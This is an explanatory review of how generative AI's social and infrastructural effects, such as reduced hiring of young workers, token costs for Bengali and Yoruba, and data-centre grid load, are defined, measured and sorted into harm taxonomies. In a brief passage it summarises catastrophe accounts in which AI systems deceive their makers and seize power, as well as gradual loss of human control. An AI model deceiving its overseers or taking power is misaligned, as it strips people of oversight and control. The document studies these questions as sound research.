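# Social and infrastructural effects of generative AI: how they are defined, measured and assessed

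## What counts as an impact when nothing has malfunctioned

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of existing material and produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code. Its social effects are changes in how people work, earn, learn and think. Its infrastructural effects are changes in shared systems, such as the electricity grid, that AI uses or that come to rely on it. Some of these effects start with a software error, but others would occur even if the software made none. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether an assessment of an AI system should count effects that don't depend on errors.

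In an invented case, a retailer buys a chat assistant that correctly answers every customer's question in every language the customers use. Over the next two years, the retailer hires fewer beginners for its call centre because the assistant now handles the simple questions on which beginners used to learn the job. The data centre that runs the assistant adds to demand on the local grid. The retailer also pays more for an answer in Bengali than for the same answer in English, because the vendor charges by the token, a unit of text, and the Bengali answer takes more tokens. The retailer's engineers would not find any of these effects by checking the assistant's answers.

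In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at US firms to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high exposure to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, not the likelihood that the job will disappear. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. This left employment in the more exposed group about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed group. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and much less because people left or lost their jobs. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap, because it shrinks when they account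 for education and some of the divergence predates generative AI. They also found no widespread job losses across the economy.

A language model can be working as designed and still cost more to use in some languages than in others. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most vendors charge by the token. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 pieces of help for beginning programmers out of English and divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in the original. With the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the average ratio was 1.56 for Bengali and 2.37 for Yoruba. The count depends only on the tokenizer, so they did not run a model, and no test of a model's answers could have revealed the difference. For short questions, the difference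 adds little to the bill, about 7 cents per thousand requests in Bengali and 18 cents in Yoruba at the May 2026 price for input. It matters more in long conversations, because a model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once has room for only about 82,000 tokens' worth of English content when the text is in Bengali. The Yoruba figure is less reliable because it rests on machine translations that the team checked only for obvious faults. An earlier study of OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages, *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), also found that speakers of many of them paid more, and that they got poorer results.

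### Failure, harm and impact

A *foundation model* is a general model, trained on broad data, on which companies build many products. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, concede that the term is nebulous and define it by use. They include models trained to follow instructions in general but exclude those that a developer has adapted to a particular job. The retailer's assistant is therefore a product, and the foundation model underneath it may also be used to draft contracts and tutor children. The *base system* is the model plus components such as its training data, considered before anyone has fixed a use for it. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, separate impacts that an evaluator can examine in the base system from those that appear only among people and society.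 The retailer's token bill comes from the base system, while the missing trainee posts depend on what the retailer decides to do with the time it saves.

A *technical failure* is behaviour that departs from what the system's developer or user intended, such as a false answer or a leak of private data. *Harm* is damage to someone's health, income, rights or other interests, and *risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The definitions of failure and risk follow *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers. The report's glossary defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. Nobody misuses the retailer's assistant and it never malfunctions, so it counts as safe under this definition even if it harms the beginners.

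Bengio and colleagues put such effects under a separate heading, *systemic risks*, which they define as risks that come from changes in human behaviour, organisations or social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The European Union's AI Act uses the same term to mean nearly the opposite, risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Two people who agree that a developer should study systemic risk can therefore have quite different studies in mind.

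*Social impact* is broader than any of these. It is the effect of a system on people and society over any period, whether or not the system malfunctions. Solaiman and colleagues define it similarly but concentrate on harms that are active and measurable. The broad sense also includes benefits that a list of harms would omit, such as a customer getting a correct answer at midnight.

Many social impacts are *externalities*, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. If the power company spreads the cost of a new line over all its customers, households near the data centre help pay for a service they didn't buy. The extra cost of answers in Bengali is different, because the retailer is a party to the transaction and pays it, at least until it passes the cost on or drops the language. The beginners are harder to classify. They are outside the transaction, but economists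 usually treat losses caused by ordinary changes in market demand separately from costs such as pollution, since any firm that buys a better tool or wins customers from a rival causes such losses. Whether an assessment of AI should count the beginners' losses therefore depends on its purpose rather than on the definition of an externality.

Calling AI *sociotechnical* means treating the technology and the people and institutions around it as one system. On this view, the assistant, the retailer's staffing budget and the vendor's price list together reduced hiring. The same assistant could have a different impact at another retailer, which might move its beginners to harder calls and hire as many as before.

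### Load and dependence

In one of its two senses, "infrastructural" refers to the load that AI puts on shared systems: power, water, chips, and the online content from which models learn. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reported International Energy Agency (IEA) findings that electricity demand rose by 17% for data centres and 50% for AI-focused centres in 2025, while the world's total demand rose by 3%. These growth rates are a poor guide to the effect on a particular town, because data centres cluster. According to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, the IEA expects these large, concentrated and quickly built sites to require new power plants and grid investment nearby, and it warned that prices could rise in some regions if that investment does not match demand from data centres.

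The other is the dependence of other systems on AI. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, gives the example of oil and gas, where one expert described AI in use from exploration to leak detection. The study argues more broadly that because a few companies supply the models, otherwise unconnected sectors come to share the same technical parts and may fail together. This is expert judgement about how systems are connected, which is weaker evidence than a record of failures would be.

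*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two ways that shared parts can cause trouble. Suppose a bank, a clinic and a retailer all run on one foundation model. If a single flaw in the model stops all their systems, engineers call it a common-mode failure. If the bank's system stops and the retailer then cannot take payments, the failure has spread from one service to another. An investigator who sees both go down at once cannot yet tell which of these happened, and the remedies differ. A second supplier of models guards against the common flaw, while a way to take payments without the bank's system guards against the spread. The damage depends on what the services do, how long they stay down and what people can use instead.

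This kind of dependence counts as an effect without a malfunction because it builds up while everything works, even though the harm may appear only when something breaks. Load and dependence can also occur together, as when a grid operator uses AI to forecast the demand that AI data centres create. Both are easy to miss. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's 1999 argument that people whom infrastructure serves well don't notice it until it breaks down or shuts someone out. A developer who works in English has little reason to think about tokenizers, but one who builds the same product in Yoruba sees their effect on the first bill, because the same content takes more tokens and so costs more.

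### Evaluation, assessment and mitigation

An *evaluation* applies criteria fixed in advance, so it can be used to compare systems. An *impact assessment* is a structured study of a system's likely or actual effects, made to inform a decision such as whether to buy, release or withdraw it. Reuel and colleagues liken evaluation to a standardised test and assessment to an essay, because an assessor may find effects that nobody listed at the start. The distinction is not strict. Bengio and colleagues count studies of potential impacts as evaluations, and Reuel and colleagues themselves use the term "social impact evaluations" because computer scientists are used to the word "evaluation".

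An evaluation of the retailer's assistant might put the same 500 questions to it in ten languages and record the errors, tokens and energy per answer. An assessment would start from the retailer's decision to buy the assistant. The assessor would ask the call-centre managers about their hiring plans and the power company about the data centre. The assessor might also learn from a team leader, though not from any test set, that nearly all the supervisors began as trainees, so without new trainees there will be nobody to promote in five years.

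Neither exercise changes anything by itself. *Mitigation* is action to reduce a harm. For example, the retailer could keep some simple calls for trainees, the vendor could charge per answer, and the data centre's operator could pay for the new power line. Solaiman and colleagues describe evaluation as a precursor to such action, and add that no evaluation can justify a use of AI that violates people's rights.

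Impact assessment is much older than generative AI. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), from the AI Now Institute, proposed applying the idea to software that helps public agencies make decisions. An agency would assess the system and disclose it before buying, invite comments, let outside researchers examine it in use, and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. Machine-learning researchers tried a lighter form of assessment on their own work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required every paper to discuss its broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The average statement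 was 169 words long, and about a tenth of the papers in effect opted out. The longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The conference replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021. Under its current rules (NeurIPS, 2026), authors must complete the checklist and should still consider harm to society, but they need not write a separate section on it.

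### Where opinion divides

There are three main positions on what to do about effects like the retailer's. Solaiman and colleagues want assessors to study social and infrastructural effects alongside the behaviour of models. Reuel and colleagues agree, and argue that leaving these effects out understates the risks of deploying a system, since a model can do well on tests of ability and still impose burdens on workers and the environment. People who favour a narrower scope would have AI assessors concentrate on what a developer can test and control, or on the gravest dangers, and leave effects on jobs and power lines to the institutions that already deal with labour and energy. Bengio and colleagues partly take this narrower approach. They restrict themselves to emerging risks from the most capable systems and intend their work to complement studies of broader social impacts, although they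 do cover the labour market. A third group thinks assessment is too weak, because a company can fully document a harm and continue to cause it.

The facts are also in dispute. Economists have not established how much of the gap among young American workers is due to AI, or whether AI helps less skilled workers catch up with their colleagues. It is unclear whether poorer countries gain more from access to capable models than they lose through prices, languages and the distribution of chips and data centres. People also disagree about how much of the demand for electricity and water comes from AI, who near the data centres pays for it, and how AI companies' use of the open web affects the sites that everyone shares. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken users' critical thinking, but the size and duration of the effect are not yet known. Developers disclose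 little about the burdens on people who label, rate and moderate material for AI systems.

In all of these disputes, effects are hard to measure and attribute. To show that the assistant kept ten beginners from being hired, someone has to know how many the retailer would have hired without it (the *counterfactual*), and then decide how much of the difference to attribute to the model and how much to the retailer. Assessment also depends on developers, who Reuel and colleagues point out are the only ones able to report with authority on their costs, infrastructure and moderation labour. Developers may have little reason to publish these figures unless customers or the law require it.

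## The case for assessing social and infrastructural effects alongside model behaviour

People who want assessments to cover jobs, electricity and prices as well as a model's answers don't claim that testing models is useless. Solaiman and colleagues think that tests run without a context give only narrow insights, but that they can still catch outputs that would be unacceptable anywhere. The case for broad assessment concerns what such tests leave out:

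1. Whether a system harms people depends on who uses it, for what purpose and under what conditions, as well as on the model.
2. Some effects appear only when many people or organisations use the system.
3. The effects fall unevenly, and some fall on people who never use the system.
4. A test of the model alone leaves out the users, the scale and the bystanders.
5. Anyone who releases, buys or regulates a system on the strength of model tests alone will therefore miss some of its effects, possibly including serious ones.
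6. Assessments meant to inform those decisions should therefore cover such effects too.

Solaiman and colleagues accept that technical evaluations can isolate some aspects of social impact in a particular system, but they think a holistic evaluation also includes "human and infrastructural social harms". The weakest part of their argument is the last step, where they assume that an assessment of an AI system is the right place to study everything the model tests miss.

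The same test result can be acceptable in one product and not in another. A model that gets one fact in fifty wrong may be fine for drafting short stories but dangerous for summarising the news, because readers expect news to be true. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a similar comparison to make this argument.

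Small studies can miss two kinds of effect. Some harms are so rare that a small study will probably not find them. If an assistant seriously misleads one user in 2,000, a trial with 500 users has about a 78% chance of including nobody who is misled, but the assistant would mislead 50,000 people among 100 million users. Other effects arise only when many people use a system. One student who plans an essay with an assistant doesn't change the variety of essays, but if the whole year does so, the essays may become more alike, even if each is good. Weidinger and colleagues cite this kind of sameness in creative work and research as an effect that emerges only with wide adoption.

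Averages and safety measures can both hide uneven effects across groups. Developers filter toxic language out of their systems, but Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which such filters removed a disproportionate amount of content from some groups. A filter like that can improve a model's toxicity score while making those groups less visible.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Safety engineers met a similar problem decades before generative AI. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, traces *system safety*, the practice of looking for hazards in a whole system from the earliest stage of design, to the US missile programmes of the 1950s. On the first projects, every designer, manager and engineer had some responsibility for safety, but nobody was assigned to look after the whole system, so problems where the parts met went unnoticed. Within 18 months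 of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos. In one accident, the first fuelled missile to be lowered back into its silo fell the last five feet and destroyed the silo. The designers of the elevator's counterweights had considered only raising a fuelled missile to fire it, not lowering it again after a test.

Leveson concludes that safety is an *emergent property*, which belongs to a system as a whole and can't be established by checking its components one by one. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although neither its legs nor its software had failed. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal, which was normal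 for those legs. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines.

A chemical plant, another of Leveson's examples, is closer to the disputes about AI because the harm can continue for years without any single accident. The plant may make its product reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Its purpose is to make chemicals, and protecting bystanders from toxic material is a constraint on how it does so. Testing the product's purity would not detect the releases. Similarly, checking the answers of the retailer's chat assistant in the previous section would not detect its wider effects.

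These cases are good evidence that testing parts separately misses effects of the whole system, but they are less helpful for deciding what to do about those effects. Everyone involved agreed that a crashed lander was a loss, and its designers controlled both the legs and the software. With generative AI, people disagree about whether fewer trainee posts in call centres is a loss to society or an ordinary adjustment, and no organisation controls both the model and every retailer's hiring.

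### Misinformation at three layers

Weidinger and colleagues adapt system safety to generative AI by dividing evaluation into three layers. *Capability* evaluation covers the model and its technical components, including training data and outputs. *Human interaction* evaluation covers effects on people who use the system or see its output. *Systemic impact* evaluation covers the system's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Each layer adds context to the one before, but evaluators can work on all three at once. Most of the evaluations they found in 2023 covered only capability.

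Their main worked example is misinformation, and one incident they mention shows why assessing it takes more than one layer. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The system that produced the image may have done just what its user asked.

At the capability layer, an evaluator can measure how often a model produces false statements, for instance by checking its answers against Wikipedia. But falsity alone is a poor guide to harm. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but will mislead hardly anyone. Weidinger and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how realistic an output looks and whether it concerns something newsworthy, such as a protest shortly before an election. These measures have problems too. Critics say, for example, that automated scores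 for the realism of images match human judgement poorly.

At the human interaction layer, the evaluator tests whether people are actually deceived. Experimenters can show participants a mixture of synthetic and genuine material, ask which is which, and measure whether their beliefs change. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than misinformation written by humans. Experiments can also show whether a remedy backfires. Earlier research on false news found that labelling some items as false can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled items. If the same holds for labels on AI-generated content, a developer could accurately label everything its model produces and still make people more credulous about other material, an effect that no test of the model would reveal.

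At the systemic layer, the evaluator studies whole populations, for example by tracking trust in the news or the share of synthetic material in what people read. The results depend partly on things outside the AI system, such as whether a country has fact-checkers that people trust. One harm at this layer can occur however accurate a model's outputs are. Once people know that AI can fabricate a convincing video, someone caught on a genuine video can weaken that evidence by calling it fake.

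The evidence usually becomes harder to interpret as evaluation moves from the model to its users and then to society. Anyone with access can repeat a test of a model's answers. Experiments on people take longer and may not reflect ordinary use. A fall in public trust has many possible causes and shows up only after a system is in use. Weidinger and colleagues describe measures for each layer but do not apply all of them to one system. Their example shows that the three kinds of evaluation measure different things, but not how often a system that does well on one does badly on another.

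### What a good safety score can hide

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance, and that 68% used isolated prompts rather than longer conversations. Some 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. They argue that strong results "can foster a false sense of security" and distract from systemic risks.

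A simple calculation shows how a score can mislead even about the behaviour it measures. Yu and colleagues multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of harmful request by the share of real conversations in which people make such requests:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 95.1% of the benchmark's requests for hateful or toxic content and 80.6% of those involving violence or extremism. It therefore failed about four times as often on violence. In a collection of real chats, however, 0.14% of requests fell into the hateful category and 0.79% into the violent one. Multiplying gives about 7 failures per 100,000 requests for hate and about 150 for violence, a gap of more than twenty times. (The paper prints a still higher figure for violence, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

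Two models that fail equally often can differ in the harm they cause if one has many more users. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on invented conversations with US teenagers about mental health. In those about a suicide attempt that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The team estimated the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's, mainly because it put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The estimate rests on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such help, and it measures exposure to poor responses rather than observed injuries. Still, a health authority deciding where to act first would see a large difference between two models that look the same to a buyer comparing these failure rates.

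Yu and colleagues studied benchmarks, not the people who rely on them. It is reasonable to infer from what the scores omit that good scores make decision-makers overconfident, but the review contains no case of an official or a company being misled by a score. Many of its ten recommendations, such as reporting uncertainty and justifying severity scales, would also improve benchmarks without broadening them. Someone who wanted assessors to stick to model behaviour could accept those recommendations and still reject the call to assess whole systems.

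### The route from catastrophic risk

Other researchers reached a similar conclusion out of concern that AI could contribute to war or to a permanent loss of human control. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI's dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. They added *structure*, meaning the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Their example is the railway before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but on this account they did harm even though they worked as intended.

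Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They also mention monopoly, the replacement of workers and the erosion of privacy, which are similar to Solaiman and colleagues' concerns.

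What looks like a technical accident can also have structural causes that better software would not remove. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

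The categories also overlap in the Uber case. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented in a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was to blame. By that standard the crash was only partly structural, since identifiable engineers disabled the brake. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Looking for structural causes in every case is probably more useful than sorting harms into three categories.

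*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea furthest. It describes how people could lose control of society without AI systems deceiving their makers and seizing power, as they do in many accounts of AI catastrophe. The paper argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US output. If AI did most of that work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that didn't, and governments would depend less on their citizens. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they need less from taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

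Solving a problem in one area could create one in another. A government might tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. This would protect people's spending power, but citizens would then rely on the state for their living while the state no longer relied on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think that enough changes of this kind could leave people unable to influence their institutions or, at worst, to meet their basic needs. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions correctly, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

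This argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every role. The absence so far of widespread job losses in the US neither confirms nor refutes it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in such scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in history people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider regulation and other checks, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken them, but they say little about mass conflict. Jedlička's objection makes their outcome less certain, but if that outcome depends on strikes, elections and public fear, model tests predict even less of it.

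### Does this belong in an assessment of a model?

Even if all these effects are real and important, it doesn't follow that whoever assesses a model should study wages or the health of democracy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that in many structural cases the risk would stay about the same if one actor behaved differently. A report on such a risk would therefore give a single developer little to act on, and the more structural the harm, the less an assessment of one model can help reduce it. If the retailer's vendor withdrew its assistant, for example, the retailer could buy a competitor's and hire just as few trainees.

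The researchers' proposals also support assessing more than model behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, all of which describe a country or an economy rather than a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford to live. It assigns much of the work of managing this risk to those who oversee AI's integration into society and make sure that people's needs are met. Even Weidinger and colleagues think that governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to evaluate systemic impacts.

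Some social effects belong in an assessment of a model because they differ between models or the developer can change them. Examples include the number of tokens in a Bengali answer, the energy used per answer, and the quality of responses to distressed teenagers, together with the number of teenagers who receive them. A reasonable test is whether a finding could change a decision about that system. A finding that trust in all news media had fallen would usually fail this test, while evidence that one product's labels mislead its users would pass.

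Waiting for other institutions to find the rest also has drawbacks. Weidinger and colleagues point out that evidence gathered after release comes too late to guide a model's development, and that society may by then be locked into a harmful technology. Forecasts and pilot projects provide evidence earlier, but it is less reliable. For example, a pilot in one firm can show an effect that disappears once every firm has adopted the same tool.

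If developers check answers, labour ministries watch jobs and energy regulators watch the grid, problems that cross the boundaries between them may go unnoticed, as happened with the Atlas missile. The US military responded through the Air Force, which was buying the missiles, rather than asking the maker of each part to study the whole missile. According to Leveson, the Air Force issued a specification for system safety in 1962, and the Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal safety programme written into its contract. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a large buyer or a regulator that could demand information from developers and combine it with evidence from workplaces and power companies.

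## How the categories of impact are defined

A regulator who wants to combine evidence from developers, workplaces and power companies first needs a list of effects to ask about. Researchers have written dozens of these lists and disagree about what belongs on them. The differences matter because assessors are more likely to look for effects on their list.

### A framework in two halves

Solaiman and colleagues released their framework in 2023 and later revised it. They first held two workshops with thirty people from industry, universities, civil society and government. In the first, the participants discussed the possible impacts of systems that generate text, images, video, audio or a mixture, and drew up the basic framework. In the second, they grouped the impacts into broader categories, collected existing evaluation methods and considered whether they were feasible. Thirty more researchers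 joined at a conference session in 2023, and contributors reviewed the literature on each category over a year.

The paper focuses its definition of social impact on "active, measurable, harmful impacts". In practice, this covers impacts that have already been documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods. It excludes harms from generative models inside robots, self-driving cars and military drones. The paper applies the word "measurable" loosely. For example, it includes a category for the work of data labellers, although it says a lack of published information makes that work hard to evaluate.

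The first half of the framework has seven categories for the base system. Four of them concern how the system behaves:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms, meaning how it portrays different groups
- cultural values and sensitive content, meaning whose norms its output reflects
- disparate performance, meaning whether it works worse for some groups than for others
- privacy and data protection, including whether it reveals personal information from its training data

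The other three categories are financial costs, environmental costs and carbon emissions, and data and content moderation labour. They concern what it takes to build and run the system. An evaluator needs invoices, meter readings and employment records to assess them, because a model's answers contain little information about them.

The second half has five categories for people and society, each with its own subcategories:

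- trustworthiness and autonomy: trust in media and information, overreliance on outputs, and personal privacy and sense of self
- inequality, marginalisation and violence: community erasure, the long-term embedding of marginalisation, and abusive or violent content
- concentration of authority: militarisation, surveillance and weaponisation, and the imposition of norms and values
- labour and creativity: intellectual property and ownership, and the economy and labour market
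- ecosystem and environment: widening resource gaps, and environmental impacts

Community erasure happens when filters and other safety measures suppress the language of a particular group. The "ecosystem" category covers AI research and business as well as the natural environment, so it includes both the gap between rich and poor laboratories and carbon emissions.

Solaiman and colleagues connect every base category to at least one societal category. Financial costs, for example, lead to widening resource gaps. An evaluator of the base system estimates what a developer spends on data, chips and staff, and what customers pay to use the model. These costs help determine who can afford to train, test or host a model. An evaluator of the societal effect then tracks how computing power and other resources are distributed between companies and universities, and between countries. The cost alone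 doesn't show how wide the gap is. A university might be unable to afford a training run that a government could pay for, and a grant of computing time could allow the university to train the model even if the cost stayed the same.

Environmental impact is also evaluated at two levels. At the base level, an evaluator measures the energy used to train and run a model and converts it into carbon emissions, although researchers have not agreed on what the total should include. At the societal level, the evaluator looks at how the effects are distributed. Solaiman and colleagues say that mining, the water consumption of data centres and carbon emissions disproportionately affect the Global South. The evaluator also needs to know where a data centre is, because the same water consumption can have very different effects in a dry region than in a wet one.

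Labour also appears in both halves, but here the two categories cover different people. The base category includes people who label data and moderate content for AI systems, while the societal category includes people whose jobs AI might change. An assessor who checked the labellers' contracts and then marked labour as complete would miss the trainees whom the retailer in the first section no longer hires.

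### Four other schemes

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) based the categories in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* on existing literature. They searched a database of computing research and followed citations to find 172 articles and frameworks about algorithms of all kinds, not only generative AI. They then grouped the harms described in these sources into five types. *Representational* harms occur when a system's portrayal of social groups reinforces an unjust hierarchy. *Allocative* harms occur when a system withholds resources or opportunities, such as housing or work, from disadvantaged groups. *Quality-of-service* harms occur when a system works worse for some groups. *Interpersonal* harms damage relations between people or communities, and include stalking, privacy violations and loss of control over one's own choices. *Social system* harms affect a society's knowledge,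 culture, politics, economy or environment.

The five types vary widely in breadth. The first three, which mostly concern unfair treatment of particular groups, cover 35 of the themes that Shelby and colleagues found in the literature, while the last two cover 134. Social system harms, for example, include unemployment, election interference and polluted rivers.

Weidinger and colleagues needed a list of harms so that they could count the existing evaluations for each. They combined earlier taxonomies into six areas. Four of them are malicious use, misinformation, human autonomy and integrity, and representation and toxicity. The area called "information and safety" covers private or dangerous information that a system might leak. The area for socioeconomic and environmental harms covers inequality and insecure work, exploitative data work, damage to creative industries, environmental damage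 and unequal access to the benefits of AI. Unlike Solaiman and colleagues, they deliberately include harms that they only anticipate, which in 2023 included a rise in net carbon emissions from widespread use of models.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection, with 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) listed just over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks. The repository's causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy sorts them by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domain called socioeconomic and environmental harm includes inequality and environmental damage, but also competition between AI developers and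 the failure of governments to keep up with them. The average framework covered only eight subdomains, and none covered more than 20.

In the second edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The only systemic risks they discuss are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a longer list that included market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and the concentration of AI research in a few countries. The second edition no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright because its writers narrowed their scope, not because they concluded that these harms had shrunk. It still discusses electricity, but mainly as a possible limit on the growth of AI.

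The five schemes put the same four subjects in quite different places:

| Scheme | Inequality | Labour | Environment | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues | Inequality, marginalisation and violence; widening resource gaps | Data and content moderation labour; economy and labour market | Environmental costs; environmental impacts | Concentration of authority |
| Shelby and colleagues | Allocative harms; socio-economic harms within social system harms | Mainly socio-economic harms within social system harms | Environmental harms within social system harms | No separate category; partly under socio-economic and political harms |
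| Weidinger and colleagues | Socioeconomic and environmental harms; unequal performance is under representation and toxicity | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | No separate category |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unfair distribution of benefits; increased inequality | Decline in employment quality; devaluation of human effort | Environmental harm | Power centralisation |
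| Bengio and colleagues | Within labour market impacts | Labour market impacts | No risk category | No risk category; reliance on a few models is among the challenges for policymakers |

Similar headings can also cover different subjects. Solaiman and colleagues use "concentration of authority" mostly for surveillance, weapons and the spread of one culture's norms. Slattery and colleagues use "power centralisation" for the wealth and influence of those who own or have access to powerful AI. They point out that "privacy" can likewise mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens.

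Conversely, one complaint can fall under several headings. Suppose a company trains an image generator on an illustrator's work without permission, and the illustrator loses commissions to it. Weidinger and colleagues put the unauthorised use under human autonomy and integrity, Solaiman and colleagues would discuss it under labour and creativity, and Shelby and colleagues treat an artist's lost income as an allocative harm.

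### The call centre under two schemes

The retailer's assistant had three main effects: fewer beginners hired, more demand on the local grid and a higher price for answers in Bengali.

Solaiman and colleagues' categories cover all three cases. The hiring belongs under the economy and labour market. The data centre's electricity use belongs under environmental costs, and its effects on the surrounding area under environmental impacts. The price of using the model in Bengali belongs under financial costs, where they mention that some languages need more tokens than others. That price might also contribute to widening resource gaps if it kept small Bengali-speaking firms from using the model. Even this framework has no obvious category for the neighbours' higher electricity bills, because the financial category is about the cost of building and using AI, and the environmental ones are mainly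 about energy, emissions and water.

The risk categories of Bengio and colleagues cover the hiring, as a labour market impact, but not the load on the grid or the price of processing Bengali text. An assessor could therefore apply them thoroughly and still report only one of the three effects. This is consistent with what Bengio and colleagues set out to do, but a buyer who mistook their categories for a complete list wouldn't think to ask the vendor about tokens or electricity.

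The narrower scheme classifies other problems better. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant issue refunds by itself, and the assistant starts paying the wrong people. Bengio and colleagues discuss errors by AI agents under malfunctions. Solaiman and colleagues have no category for a system that acts wrongly on its own, so they would probably have to discuss the refunds under overreliance.

### Why the schemes differ

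Bengio and colleagues sort risks mainly by cause, and Shelby and colleagues sort them by consequence. Weidinger and colleagues mix the two, since malicious use is a cause while most of their other areas are consequences. Weidinger and colleagues put a fake news site built to influence an election under malicious use, though it could also go under misinformation.

Whether impacts are sorted by cause or by consequence affects what an evaluator measures. An evaluator sorting by cause would test how easily people can get a model to write false news, and separately how often it makes false statements by mistake. One sorting by consequence would survey readers to find out how many hold a false belief, whatever its source. Sorting by cause is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a filter that stops propagandists won't correct accidental errors, while sorting by consequence is more useful for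 finding out who has been harmed and how badly.

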